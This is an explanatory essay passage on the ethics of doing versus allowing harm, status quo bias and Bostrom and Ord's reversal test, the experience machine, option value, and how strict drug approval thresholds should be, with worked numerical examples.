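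These results match most people's reactions, and they show that the doctrine is far from a rule about bodily movement. But they also make the doctrine depend on who is entitled to what, which may be the point in dispute when a ventilator is scarce. If the first patient is entitled to keep the machine, unplugging it starts to look like killing. A review of Woollard's later book, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), objects that the fuller account still seems to miss some clear cases of doing harm.

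Moral opinions can also affect whether people classify a case as doing or allowing harm. The encyclopedia cites experiments in which people's views of whether someone behaved badly influenced which description they chose, and similar findings about end-of-life cases. Someone may call switching off a ventilator "letting die" because they already approve of it, in which case the label adds no support to their approval.

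Past actions make it even harder to classify behavior as doing or allowing harm. Suppose you poisoned a teapot this morning and can now either warn the person about to drink from it or save five strangers from drowning. Jason Hanna's cases suggest that you must give the warning, although you should normally save five people rather than one. Yet you may not run over an innocent person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. Failing to prevent harm from your own earlier action therefore seems worse than allowing other harm but not as bad as doing harm, and a defender of the distinction has to explain why.

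### The paralysis argument

In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue that the doctrine that doing harm is worse than allowing it implies that we should do as little as possible. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other people. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. A different child then grows up, affects other people and changes which children they have. The average American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about 3 in 1,000 accidents are fatal, so roughly one driver in 100 will have a fatal one. One shopping trip may therefore eventually cause thousands of deaths, and will presumably prevent about as many.

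For a consequentialist, these effects roughly cancel out. They don't if causing a death counts for more than preventing one. Suppose the trip causes N deaths and prevents N others, and each death it causes counts w times as much as each death it prevents. The moral value of its distant effects is then:

N − wN = −(w − 1)N

If N is 1,000 and w is 2, the result is −1,000, as bad as failing to prevent 1,000 deaths. Neither the groceries nor saving a child on the way could make up for that. Staying at home also changes the future, but if you sit still, you seem only to allow what follows. Deaths you allow and lives that others save each count once, so the total is zero. The same reasoning applies to almost anything else you might do.

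Someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it might try to offset that asymmetry by saying that doing good also counts for more than allowing good. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with a case in which you have the only vial of a drug. You can save one person with it or let someone else use it to save five. If saving people yourself counted for much more than letting others save them, you should keep the vial and save the one, but clearly you should give it up.

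They also reject several attempts to exclude distant harms. A risk small enough to ignore when one life is at stake may be too large to ignore when a million are, so a low probability may not be enough to exclude a harm. It seems wrong to sell weapons to a murderous dictator even if a competitor would otherwise supply them, which suggests that we can be responsible for harm that reaches its victims through other people's choices. A long and mysterious chain of causes doesn't excuse anyone either. If you press a button on a machine that nobody understands, knowing that it will kill a member of the audience, you have killed that person.

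MacAskill and Mogensen see one alternative to inaction for people who keep the doctrine: devoting their lives to improving the long-term future, so that the expected benefits are as large as the unforeseeable harms. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Deontology, the paralysis argument, and altruistic longtermism*, argues that this doesn't work, because making a long future more likely also makes a future of enormous suffering more likely. If harm counts for much more than benefit, that extra risk would make the attempt impermissible.

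The post also questions the idea that changing who suffers amounts to doing harm. Suppose you cut in front of a driver on his way to rob a bank, delaying the robbery by a few minutes. You have affected the robbery, but you haven't harmed its victims. The comparison is imperfect, because the robber would have threatened mostly the same people anyway, whereas your shopping trip leads to the death of someone who would have lived.

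Another reply limits the rule to harm that people intend or use as a means, so it wouldn't cover the unintended effects of a shopping trip. *The Paralysis of Deontology* (2021), a philosophy blog post, attributes this suggestion to David O'Brien. A serious problem is that the limited rule wouldn't cover Foot's rescue case either, because the driver doesn't intend to kill the person on the path or use the death as a means. Anyone who accepts the limit needs a different reason why the driver must stop.

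A better solution, proposed in Unruh's *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (2020), is to ask whether an act raises anyone's risk of harm at the time it is done. Suppose Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it will probably fall on a car. She exposes drivers to a danger they did not face before. Now suppose a rock is already there, and Ann replaces it with an identical one. The new rock may fall at a different moment and kill a different driver, but nobody was safer before the swap. A shopping trip is like the swap, since it is as likely to save any particular future person as to kill them. Unruh's *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) explores the view that when an act raises nobody's risk, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it.

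MacAskill and Mogensen had anticipated this kind of reply with a case from Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance that will automatically run over a pedestrian whenever stopping would kill more people on board. Everyone in the town would be less likely to die, but buying it still seems wrong. Unruh answers that the rule applies to each harm separately, so a benefit elsewhere does not cancel a harm. A product that raises the risk of one cancer and lowers the risk of another still does harm. Likewise, the ambulance makes people safer overall but adds a danger of being run over. A shopping trip adds no such danger, because it is as likely to prevent each distant harm as to cause it.

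Unruh's reply avoids paralysis without giving up Foot's verdict in the rescue case, since driving on makes the death of the person on the path almost certain. Defenders must accept that some harm they cause is no worse than harm they allow, but this is easier to accept than a ban on shopping. Unruh concedes that not everyone will see much difference between putting a rock on the rail and replacing one.

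### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from. Baron thinks people learn rules such as "do no harm" because they usually lead to good results, then apply them where they don't. Rachels gave a similar explanation when he said that people learn about killing from reports of murders. As an argument against the doctrine, this becomes:

1. People believe the doctrine mainly because of their intuitions about particular cases.
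2. Those intuitions come from a process that does not respond to what matters morally.
3. Intuitions that come from such a process are poor evidence.

The debunking argument concludes that people have little reason to believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it, because the process that produces this belief does not respond to what matters morally. Defenders of the doctrine usually reject that claim about the process. Baron's experiments show that many people distinguish acts from omissions even when intentions and outcomes are the same. This is a failure to respond to what matters only if nothing besides intentions and outcomes matters, and defenders think the difference between doing and allowing matters too. Without an independent argument that only intentions and outcomes count, the debunking argument assumes its conclusion.

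Some versions avoid this problem by linking the intuitions to something that even a defender would call irrelevant. *The Paralysis of Deontology* suggests that people object most to harms they can see or touch. This would explain why it sounds absurd to forbid shopping to protect unknown future victims. But it doesn't explain the reaction to Bob, since Victor is just as visible when Bob drives past as when he pushes the boulder.

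Tamara Horowitz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong drew a similar argument from an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky. Participants imagined a disease that would kill 600 people unless someone intervened. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% preferred the certain option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die, and only 22% preferred the certain one. Both groups faced the same choice, but people apparently think of a death as a loss and of a failure to save someone as a missed gain. If the same habit makes killing seem worse than letting die, that intuition may depend on how the case is worded.

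Kamm replies with a case in which everyone faces a loss. You are driving five healthy people to hospital for a medicine that will protect them from snakes about to invade the town. You can get there in time only by running over a healthy person in the road. All six stand to lose a healthy life, but it still seems wrong to drive on. Kamm adds that wording doesn't affect whether someone does or allows harm, because that usually depends on what would have happened if they had not intervened.

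Camilla Colombo thinks this reply assumes a particular account of the distinction, but argues that unreliable intuitions about borderline cases don't discredit the clear ones. Colombo treats the distinction as a rule of thumb for identifying who is especially responsible for a harm, one that works well in ordinary cases and less well in strange or vaguely described ones. That seems a fair response to the disease problem, which doesn't compare an act with an omission. It is a weaker defense of the doctrine's more elaborate cases, such as Henry's sealed room.

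A defender can also deny that the doctrine rests mainly on intuitions about cases. Quinn and Woollard argue from what it takes for a body to belong to someone. Samuel Scheffler argues that to hold yourself to any moral standard, you must see yourself as in charge of your own conduct, and that controlling your conduct is something you do, not merely allow. He concludes that people who treat one another as responsible must give special importance to what they do. These arguments also start from intuitions, but general ones about ownership and responsibility, which experiments on the tennis player and the disease don't directly challenge.

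### Where the charge of bias is strongest

The reasons for the doctrine are weakest when the same person faces both risks. Quinn and Woollard want to stop people from sacrificing someone for the benefit of others, but a parent deciding on a flu vaccine is comparing two dangers to one child. If the vaccine would kill 6 in 10,000 children and the flu would kill 10, vaccinating gives the child a better chance of living and doesn't sacrifice the child for anyone else. The child's authority over their own body isn't a reason to refuse the vaccine either, since a child who wanted to live and could choose would choose the smaller risk.

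Vaccination differs from the ambulance case, which a defender might cite as another example of an act that seems wrong although it makes everyone safer. The ambulance runs over a pedestrian to save its passengers, whereas a child is vaccinated for the child's own protection. A parent could still insist on a rule against killing that applies even when following it puts the child in more danger, but would need a reason for the rule other than protecting the child.

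The charge is also strong when people change their verdict because of the wording. In the disease problem, if the two groups were alike, at least half of the participants would have preferred the certain option under one description and the gamble under the other (72% − 22% = 50%). Unless they took "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200", the options were the same under both descriptions. Someone who would let a doctor "stop treatment" but not "switch off the ventilator" is also responding only to the wording, if both phrases describe the same act, done at the same patient's request. Foot, Quinn and Woollard disagree about how to classify that act, but none of them would classify it differently because of the phrase used.

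## The reversal test for status quo bias

The disease problem reveals an inconsistency because researchers can describe one choice in two ways and compare the answers. An opinion about a new technology or a social reform usually comes in only one version. Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test for opinions of this kind, and one person can apply it without running an experiment:

1. Someone believes that changing a quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall.
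2. Ask them whether changing it in the other direction would have good consequences.
3. If they think that would be bad too, ask why the present value should be better than the values on either side of it.
4. If they have no good answer, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The status quo here is the current value of the quantity. Bostrom and Ord's main example is intelligence. Suppose doctors could safely and cheaply raise everyone's intelligence through genetic engineering. Critics have predicted that smarter people would get bored sooner, compete harder and invent deadlier weapons. The bioethicist Søren Holm doubted that anyone would gain if everyone improved, and asked what status Eton and Oxford would have if everyone could go there. Yet hardly any critics would welcome a treatment that made everyone slightly less intelligent. This commits them to thinking that human intelligence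 is at a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse.

To see why that would be surprising, imagine a graph with average intelligence along the bottom and the goodness of the consequences up the side. If f(x) is how good things are at the value x, then x is a local optimum when, for every small change d:

f(x − d) < f(x) and f(x + d) < f(x)

Only the peaks of the curve meet this condition. Almost everywhere else the curve slopes, so a small step uphill makes things better. If the curve has three peaks and the quantity could equally well have had any of 100 values, it has a 3% chance of being at a peak. Bostrom and Ord think anyone who believes in such a coincidence should explain it.

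The 3% figure holds only if the present value is unrelated to what is good, and the two are often related. If a doctor has adjusted a patient's dose until raising or lowering it would do harm, for example, the dose is at a local optimum because of those adjustments. People who oppose both an increase and a decrease are therefore not automatically wrong, but they need to give a reason. A smooth curve of benefit is nearly flat close to its peak, so slight changes there do little harm. Someone who thinks that even a slight change in either direction would be a serious loss must believe that the peak is unusually sharp, and that needs more explanation.

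Bostrom and Ord add that the test is less decisive for large changes. Someone can think that both doubling and halving the rainfall would be bad without believing that the present rainfall is perfect. The best amount only has to lie somewhere between half and twice the present amount.

### Four defences of the present value

Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to justify opposing both changes, and argue that none works for intelligence. One is based on evolution. If a larger or smaller heart had suited the human body better, natural selection would probably have produced it, so the ratio of heart size to body size may well be at a local optimum.

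Intelligence is different because its benefits and drawbacks have changed. Modern life rewards reading, arithmetic and abstract thought far more than life on the savanna did. A larger brain used to require scarce food and make birth more dangerous, but food is now plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section. The right combination of mutations may also never have occurred. In any case, natural selection favours traits that help people reproduce, which may include cruelty and cheating, rather than traits that make life go well.

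Janhonen (2023), in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, uses evolution differently, suggesting that the inclinations behind status quo bias probably have some lasting adaptive value. Bostrom and Ord's last point also applies here, because an inclination that helped our ancestors survive may be a poor guide to whether a new medical treatment would do good.

Transition costs are a better defence, because they can justify keeping the current value even if it is not the best one, as with American units of measurement. More intelligent children would need new school curricula and harder games, and might sometimes find life difficult with less intelligent parents. Bostrom and Ord reply that schools already rewrite curricula for trivial reasons, and that many clever children already have less clever parents. They add that the costs would come only once, while the benefits would be permanent. They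 admit that nobody can add up all these costs precisely, so the comparison depends on intuitions that status quo bias could distort.

A change can also be too risky even if it would probably be an improvement. Suppose it has a 90% chance of a gain worth 10 and a 10% chance of a loss worth 200. Its expected value is:

(0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 200) = −11

Bostrom and Ord accept this reasoning but point out that the uncertain consequences include unexpected gains. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or most of the other benefits. Greater intelligence might also reduce existing dangers, for example by helping people stop pandemics.

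This reply shows that uncertainty alone is not a reason to keep things as they are, but not that the likely gains are larger than the likely losses. The tribe is also a less reassuring example than it looks, because its descendants built nuclear weapons as well as writing symphonies.

The remaining defence is the person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, there may be no reason to create a more intelligent child instead of a different, less intelligent one. Bostrom and Ord reply that people alive today could still benefit from a more capable younger generation, which might cure more diseases and support them better in old age. The case for enhancing existing people is more straightforward. Almost everyone agrees that it would be foolish to make oneself less intelligent by eating lead paint,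 so they should either accept that a little more intelligence would be good for them or explain why their current level is exactly right.

A very large increase could turn someone into a different person, which might be bad for the original person. Bostrom and Ord compare this with growing up, which transforms children's minds without anyone thinking it bad for them. The comparison is helpful, but most children want and expect to grow up, and an adult may reasonably care more about staying recognisably the same.

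### Opinions that survive the test

The test does not favour every change. Suppose a treatment would make everyone four inches taller. Clothes, cars and doorways fit people of the present height, and being taller has no obvious benefit to offset the cost of replacing them. Someone could therefore oppose both an increase and a decrease in height without being biased.

An opinion can also pass the reversal test because its holder favors a change in the opposite direction. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to genetic enhancement partly because it gives parents too much control over what their children are like. Applying the test here means asking whether parents should have less control than they do now. Sandel seems to think they should, so he does not need to defend the present amount.

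Other critics raise the question but don't answer it. In 2003, the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the American government, worried that a much longer life might be worth less because its end would be out of sight. The council acknowledged that this could be a reason to undo some of the last century's gains in life expectancy. It then denied that it wanted shorter lives or that the present average was ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that, if so, the council should explain why lengthening the maximum lifespan would make things worse.

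They also apply the test to inequality. Suppose only the rich could afford to become more intelligent. People who object to this could ask whether the world would improve if the rich suffered slight brain damage. If they think it wouldn't, they need to explain why rich people's present intelligence is just right. But Bostrom and Ord concede that the test doesn't work for someone of average welfare. Making that person better or worse off would increase inequality, so equality is a reason to oppose both changes.

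### The poisoned water supply

Transition costs and risk are hard to weigh one by one, so Bostrom and Ord designed a second test, the double reversal test, that includes them all in a single judgment. They explain it with a story in which a chemical gets into the water supply and nobody can remove it. It will cause mild brain damage, but a new gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Years later, the chemical is about to disappear. The brain damage will heal, and people will become more intelligent than ever unless somebody prevents it, for example by putting more poison in the water.

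Suppose average intelligence is 100 on some scale, and the poison and the therapy each change it by 5 points:

| Situation | If nobody intervenes | If somebody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| The poison arrives | Falls to 95 | Stays at 100, thanks to the therapy |
| The poison disappears years later | Rises to 105 | Stays at 100, thanks to new poison |
| No poison has ever arrived | Stays at 100 | Rises to 105, thanks to the therapy |

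Most people would use the therapy when the poison arrives and refuse to add new poison when the original poison disappears. By refusing, they accept a rise from 100 to 105. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the same rise would be good in a world without poison, where the therapy would produce it directly.

The story separates the two meanings of "status quo". Intelligence is currently 100 in every row, but if nobody intervenes it will end up at 95, 105 or 100. When the poison disappears, people have to choose between keeping intelligence at 100 and letting it rise. If they let it rise, they evidently don't think 100 is the best level, so they can't give that as their reason for opposing enhancement in the ordinary world.

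Anyone who accepts the rise has already taken the new school curricula and the unknown risks into account, because these would follow whatever caused the rise. Bostrom and Ord consider two ways the history might matter. People in the story have had years to get used to the therapy, which might make them more comfortable with its effects, and direct enhancement might set a precedent for further enhancement. They respond by imagining a series of poisonings, each followed by therapy and recovery, that leaves people far more intelligent than they are today. They ask at which point anyone should have withheld the therapy or kept the poison.

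A weakness of the story is that adding poison to the water is a harmful act, so people might refuse because they object to poisoning, not because they think 105 is better than 100. Bostrom and Ord accept that the distinction between acting and allowing could matter morally here, but they compare only the consequences. It would be cleaner to leave out the act and ask people whether they would rather hear that the chemical is disappearing or that it will stay forever. Most would surely rather hear that it is disappearing, so the argument still seems to work.

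Both tests apply only to judgments of consequences. Someone who thinks altering human genes is wrong whatever the results could agree that a more intelligent world would be better and still oppose altering genes to create it. The tests therefore don't count against the doctrine of doing and allowing. They apply to defenders of the doctrine only when those defenders also claim that the results would be bad.

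### What a failed test establishes

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test needs a better formulation and that Bostrom and Ord should be clearer about the burden of proof. Clarke also thinks they missed one way of meeting that burden, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose. There is a good case for each complaint.

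The formulation is awkward because it covers only people who think that both changes would be bad, and many opponents of a change are unsure. Someone who has no idea whether a longer or shorter school day would help pupils can prefer to keep the current length without believing that it is a local optimum. They still need a reason to keep it, such as the disruption of changing the timetable, but the reason can be modest.

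It is also unclear what the burden of proof requires. It could mean showing that the present value is at a local optimum, which would be very demanding, or just giving some sensible reason for caution, which is fairly easy. Even a person who can give no reason may not be biased, because people often can't explain judgments that rest on long experience. Bostrom and Ord also infer that people whose opinions change after taking the test must have been biased before. But people also change their minds because an argument is clever or because they can't think of a reply on the spot.

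The reversal test needs a quantity that can go up or down. It can be applied to tax rates, working hours or the pace of AI development, but not to abolishing a monarchy, which has no opposite. It is also harder to apply to the many reforms that change several things at once. Bostrom and Ord suspect that the tests change fewer minds about economic policy than about human enhancement, and suggest that people have less status quo bias about the economy because they are more used to thinking about changes to it. Another possibility is that people already have reasons ready for the economic policies they support.

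In 2007, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to arguments in the ethics of nanotechnology that begin by supposing a technology might exist and end by treating its consequences as an urgent problem. Bostrom and Ord's example begins similarly, by assuming a treatment that is already safe and affordable. If the argument depends mostly on that assumption, critics may pass the test as soon as they consider a real treatment with side effects. The logic of the test would still hold, but it would tell us less about treatments that doctors might actually offer.

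In 2009, Christian Weidemann also connected the burden of proof in the ethics of nanotechnology with status quo bias and other biases. The other biases matter because the reversal test is designed to detect only status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord mention that opponents of enhancement could accuse its supporters of a bias towards novelty. If someone has both biases and they roughly cancel out, removing only the status quo bias would make that person's judgment worse.

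### Reasons to keep what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a defence that is not among Bostrom and Ord's four. He held that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things, even when we could replace them with something equally good or better. If a museum could destroy a great painting and get a slightly better one in exchange, it would have some reason to refuse. Cohen thought that a museum that agreed would care only about how much value the painting has, when the painting deserves to be valued as the particular thing it is.

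In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) uses Cohen's principle to argue that a preference for the status quo can be fully rational. Nebel calls this preference a bias, but in a neutral sense that does not imply a mistake. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more. Even if the new children are just as wonderful, Job has reason to wish the original ones had lived. Nebel thinks we can value a painting, a culture or a university in a similar way.

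The mere fact that something exists is not enough reason to prefer it. Nebel shows this with a story about a genie who offers to make Britain drive on the right. The change would cost nothing, and drivers would wake up with vivid memories of having always driven on that side. Most people would see no reason to prefer the left just because it is the present rule. Cohen's principle explains why this case differs from Job's, since Job's children are valuable in themselves, unlike the side of the road people drive on.

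Nebel also argues that many economists are in a poor position to call the preference irrational. They tend to hold that what someone prefers cannot make the preference irrational, as long as it is well informed and not arbitrary. Better information would not always remove a preference for the status quo, since the students who inherited the imaginary investments knew the same facts about each one. Favouring what exists now is not obviously arbitrary either. The time "now" refers to depends on when someone says it, but the person "me" refers to also depends on who says it, and nobody thinks it irrational to care about what is good for oneself. To criticise the preference, economists would have to judge that some things are not worth preferring, and they try to avoid such judgments.

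The same person may prefer a painting to its replacement while the painting exists, and prefer the replacement once the exchange has happened. Nebel argues that these preferences are not inconsistent, because the person holds them in different situations. Similarly, a parent who would not exchange their child for any other is not inconsistent, even though they would have felt the same about a different child.

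Cohen's principle gives critics a reason to oppose both increasing and decreasing intelligence, because either could damage existing ways of life. Cohen denied that the reversal test concerned this principle, because the test covers only consequences and the principle is about how to treat valuable things. Nebel disagrees and, like Jonathan Pugh, Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu, suspects that Cohen's view does involve status quo bias. Nebel argues that doing what we have reason to do can itself make an outcome better, so preserving something valuable can be one of the good consequences of keeping things as they are.

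Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the reason to preserve something may be weaker than the reasons to change it. That reason looks weak in the case of intelligence. When the chemical disappears from the water, recovery would disturb the existing way of life as much as direct enhancement would, so Cohen's principle gives us some reason to add new poison, but hardly anyone would be moved by it. The principle is more convincing when a change would destroy a particular thing, such as a language or an old city, than when it would shift an average by a few points.

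The principle also gives no reason to preserve injustice or harm. Ancient Egypt had both the pyramids and slavery, and Nebel thinks that ending an injustice usually matters more than saving the valuable things that would disappear with it. Nebel also warns that people can use the principle to rationalise far more reluctance to change than it supports.

### Leaving the experience machine

Another way to reverse a question is to describe the proposed change as the present state and ask whether people would undo it. The EA Forum's *Reversal test* distinguishes this from Bostrom and Ord's tests, which have the same purpose. Philosophers have applied it to a thought experiment by Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. People inside would believe that they were really writing novels or making friends. Nozick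 expected most people to refuse to plug in, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. Many philosophers took this to refute hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain determine how well a person's life goes.

But everyone who considers Nozick's question believes that they are living in reality, so they might refuse because they want to keep the life they have. Adam Kolber suggested in 1994 asking whether people would leave such a machine if they were already in it. Felipe De Brigard tried this with American students in a study published in 2010. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man in sunglasses comes to the door and explains that the student's brain has been plugged into a machine by mistake. He then offers to disconnect it. The students' answers depended on what they learned about their real lives:

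| Real life outside the machine | Would leave | Would stay |
|---|---|---|
| Not described | 54% | 46% |
| Prisoner in a maximum security prison | 13% | 87% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

If people valued reality above everything else, nearly all of them should have left, at least for Monaco, and they should have made the same choice if they cared only about pleasure. De Brigard concluded that many wanted to keep the life they knew, whether or not it was real. In another version, which stressed that real life would be nothing like their life so far, 59% stayed. De Brigard (2025) adds in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that risk aversion may also influence these choices.

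The status quo can't explain the differences between the rows of the table, because it was the same in every row. Far more students stayed connected when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco, so the quality of the real life mattered a great deal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that reversing Nozick's question reduced the share choosing reality to 13%, but that figure comes only from the prison version.

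The philosopher Dan Weijers objects that De Brigard's version is also open to status quo bias. The machine was now the status quo, so the bias would favour staying in it, and the answers still could not show how much people value reality. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, adds that De Brigard never gave the students Nozick's original question. When Weijers asked other students that question, 66 of 79 (84%) chose reality. De Brigard's groups also had only about 24 students or fewer each. In a group of 24, a result of 54% is compatible with a true figure between about 35% and 72%. Even 72% is well below 84%, but the two groups of students may have differed in other ways.

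Weijers tried to remove the status quo instead of reversing it. Students considered a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, where he had most of his best experiences. Boris must now choose one permanently. About 55% thought he should choose the machine, compared with 16% who would plug in when asked Nozick's question.

Less than half of this difference came from the status quo. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) reports that removing distractions from the story raised support for the machine by 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger raised it by another 12, and dividing Boris's past between the machine and reality added a further 12. Deciding for a stranger may also weaken people's attachment to their own present life, so the last 12 points may underestimate the effect of the status quo. But even the combined 24 points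 would leave much of the original preference for reality unexplained.

Boris would also have a much more enjoyable life in the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that someone can value reality and still think enough extra pleasure makes up for losing it. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people (90%) said he should choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. The result is good evidence that most people give reality some weight, though not that they give it more weight than pleasure.

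In 2011, Basil Smith offered another explanation of De Brigard's results. Students who left the machine would have lost everyone they knew and every familiar place, and Smith thought it rational to want to keep them. Weijers later found evidence that relationships matter. Of 140 Americans given a new version of Nozick's question, 42% thought they should enter a machine for life. Of 101 others, who imagined that their family and friends had already entered separate machines, 68% thought they should. The second group would lose their real relationships whatever they chose, but the machine would simulate those relationships.

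Smith's explanation resembles Cohen's principle, since people may stay in the machine to keep particular relationships and not just because they dislike change. But Cohen's principle applies only to things that exist and have value. The friends inside the machine are simulations, so a student who stays for them preserves something valuable only if a friendship can be worth keeping when the friend isn't a real person.

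## Caution and the costs of delay in public decisions

A government that puts off damming a valley can still build the dam later, but it can't restore the old valley once it has been flooded. Keeping what exists can therefore make sense even for someone with no attachment to it, because it leaves the choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, built a theory of when to postpone development on this idea. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Unlike transition costs, option value would be a reason to wait even if building the dam were free.

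Suppose the dam has a 0.7 chance of gaining 100 and a 0.3 chance of losing 200. The government can build it now, or wait a year at a cost of 5:

| Choice | If the dam would succeed (0.7) | If it would fail (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −200 | 10 |
| Wait, learn which case holds, build only if it would succeed | 95 | −5 | 65 |
| Wait, learn nothing, build anyway | 95 | −205 | 5 |

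If the government had to decide today, it should build. But if waiting a year would reveal which case holds, waiting would be worth far more than building now, because the government would avoid the loss of 200. If the year revealed nothing, the delay would waste 5.

Most studies fall somewhere between these extremes. If a study gives the right answer with probability q, whichever case holds, then waiting and following its advice is worth:

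(0.7 × q × 100) − (0.3 × (1 − q) × 200) − 5 = 130q − 65

Waiting for the study is better than building now if q, the study's reliability, is above about 0.58. Even a rather unreliable study would justify the delay here, because the delay costs little and the possible loss is so large.

The OECD ties this kind of value to uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. Irreversibility matters a great deal in the example. If the government could demolish a failed dam and limit the loss to 20, building now would be worth (0.7 × 100) − (0.3 × 20) = 64, almost as much as waiting. Delay can be irreversible too. People who die while officials study a medicine can't take it later, so the loss from waiting may be much more than 5.

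Waiting doesn't always produce new information. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Medicines often don't fit this assumption. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) reports a dangerous clotting disorder after 3.8 of every million doses. At that rate, the expected number of cases in a trial that vaccinated 20,000 people is less than 0.1. A somewhat longer or larger trial would hardly have helped, and officials could measure the risk only after millions of people had taken the vaccine.

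### Why officials may wait too long

Officials are much easier to blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified, and their doctors can often trace the illness to the drug. Patients who die during a delay die of the disease they already had, and usually nobody can tell which of them the good drug would have saved. In Italy in 2021, health workers faced manslaughter investigations after people they had vaccinated died of blood clots, according to Faranda, Alberti and colleagues (2021), in *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2 and enhance mortality from COVID-19*.

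Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, tested how having to answer for a decision affects it. Participants judged whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. They were more willing to accept it when its benefits were larger and its risks smaller, but they were especially unwilling to accept risk when the drug was not yet on sale and when they felt accountable. When the drug was not yet on sale and its risk was moderate or high, accountable participants were also especially likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more people than it would kill.

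Someone who counted only lives would have ignored whether the drug was already on sale, unless they took this as a sign of safety. Tetlock and Boettger think that loss aversion and the wish to avoid blame reinforced each other. The participants who hesitated also reasoned about the problem in more complex ways, so a lack of thought does not explain their hesitation. Tetlock and Boettger were cautious about calling the result a bias, because a choice that looks irrational in one ethical or political framework can be reasonable in another. For example, an official would have good reason to be cautious out of fear that one scandal would make the public refuse the next ten drugs, but not out of fear for their own career.

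Making officials less accountable is not an obvious remedy. Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, conclude that accountability reduces bias in some conditions, has no effect in others and increases it in the rest. Holding officials responsible for deaths from delay as well might help, but this would first require estimates of those deaths.

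### How strict drug approval should be

Regulators usually require a trial result so strong that a useless drug would have only a 2.5% chance of producing it. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which threshold would do the least harm overall. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, it was between 23.9% and 27.8%, which makes the usual threshold far too strict by this standard. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual threshold is somewhat too lax.

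An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the method in detail. With N patients, the expected harm from wrong decisions is:

(½ × α × N × c₁) + (½ × β × N × c₂)

Here α is the chance of approving a drug that doesn't work, and β is the chance of rejecting one that does. The harm per patient is c₁ for the first mistake, which exposes people to side effects without benefit, and c₂ for the second. The halves come from assuming that the drug is as likely to work as not. For a trial of a given size, a looser approval threshold raises α and lowers β.

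Using American data on death and disability, Montazerhodjat and Lo set the harm of approving a useless drug at 0.07 for every drug, on a scale where 1 is death. They set the harm of rejecting a good drug at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. By these values, rejecting a good drug for pancreatic cancer is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one, but for prostate cancer it is slightly less bad.

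They also counted the harm caused by running the trial. If the drug works, a trial with 1,000 patients in each group delays it long enough to cause 4% of the harm of rejecting it. Partly for this reason, the best trial has 1,027 patients in each group for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 for prostate cancer. The best threshold was looser than 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases they studied, and stricter for the other five.

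The exact thresholds depend on doubtful assumptions. The calculation counts the harm of losing an effective drug as the full severity of the disease, as if the drug would have cured it, and assumes that every drug has the same side effects. If most drugs that reach this stage fail, the starting probability that a drug works should be below a half, and the threshold should be stricter. Regulators could use evidence from earlier research to set that probability. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) discusses draft FDA guidance that treats such starting assumptions as information from before the study rather than as personal beliefs.

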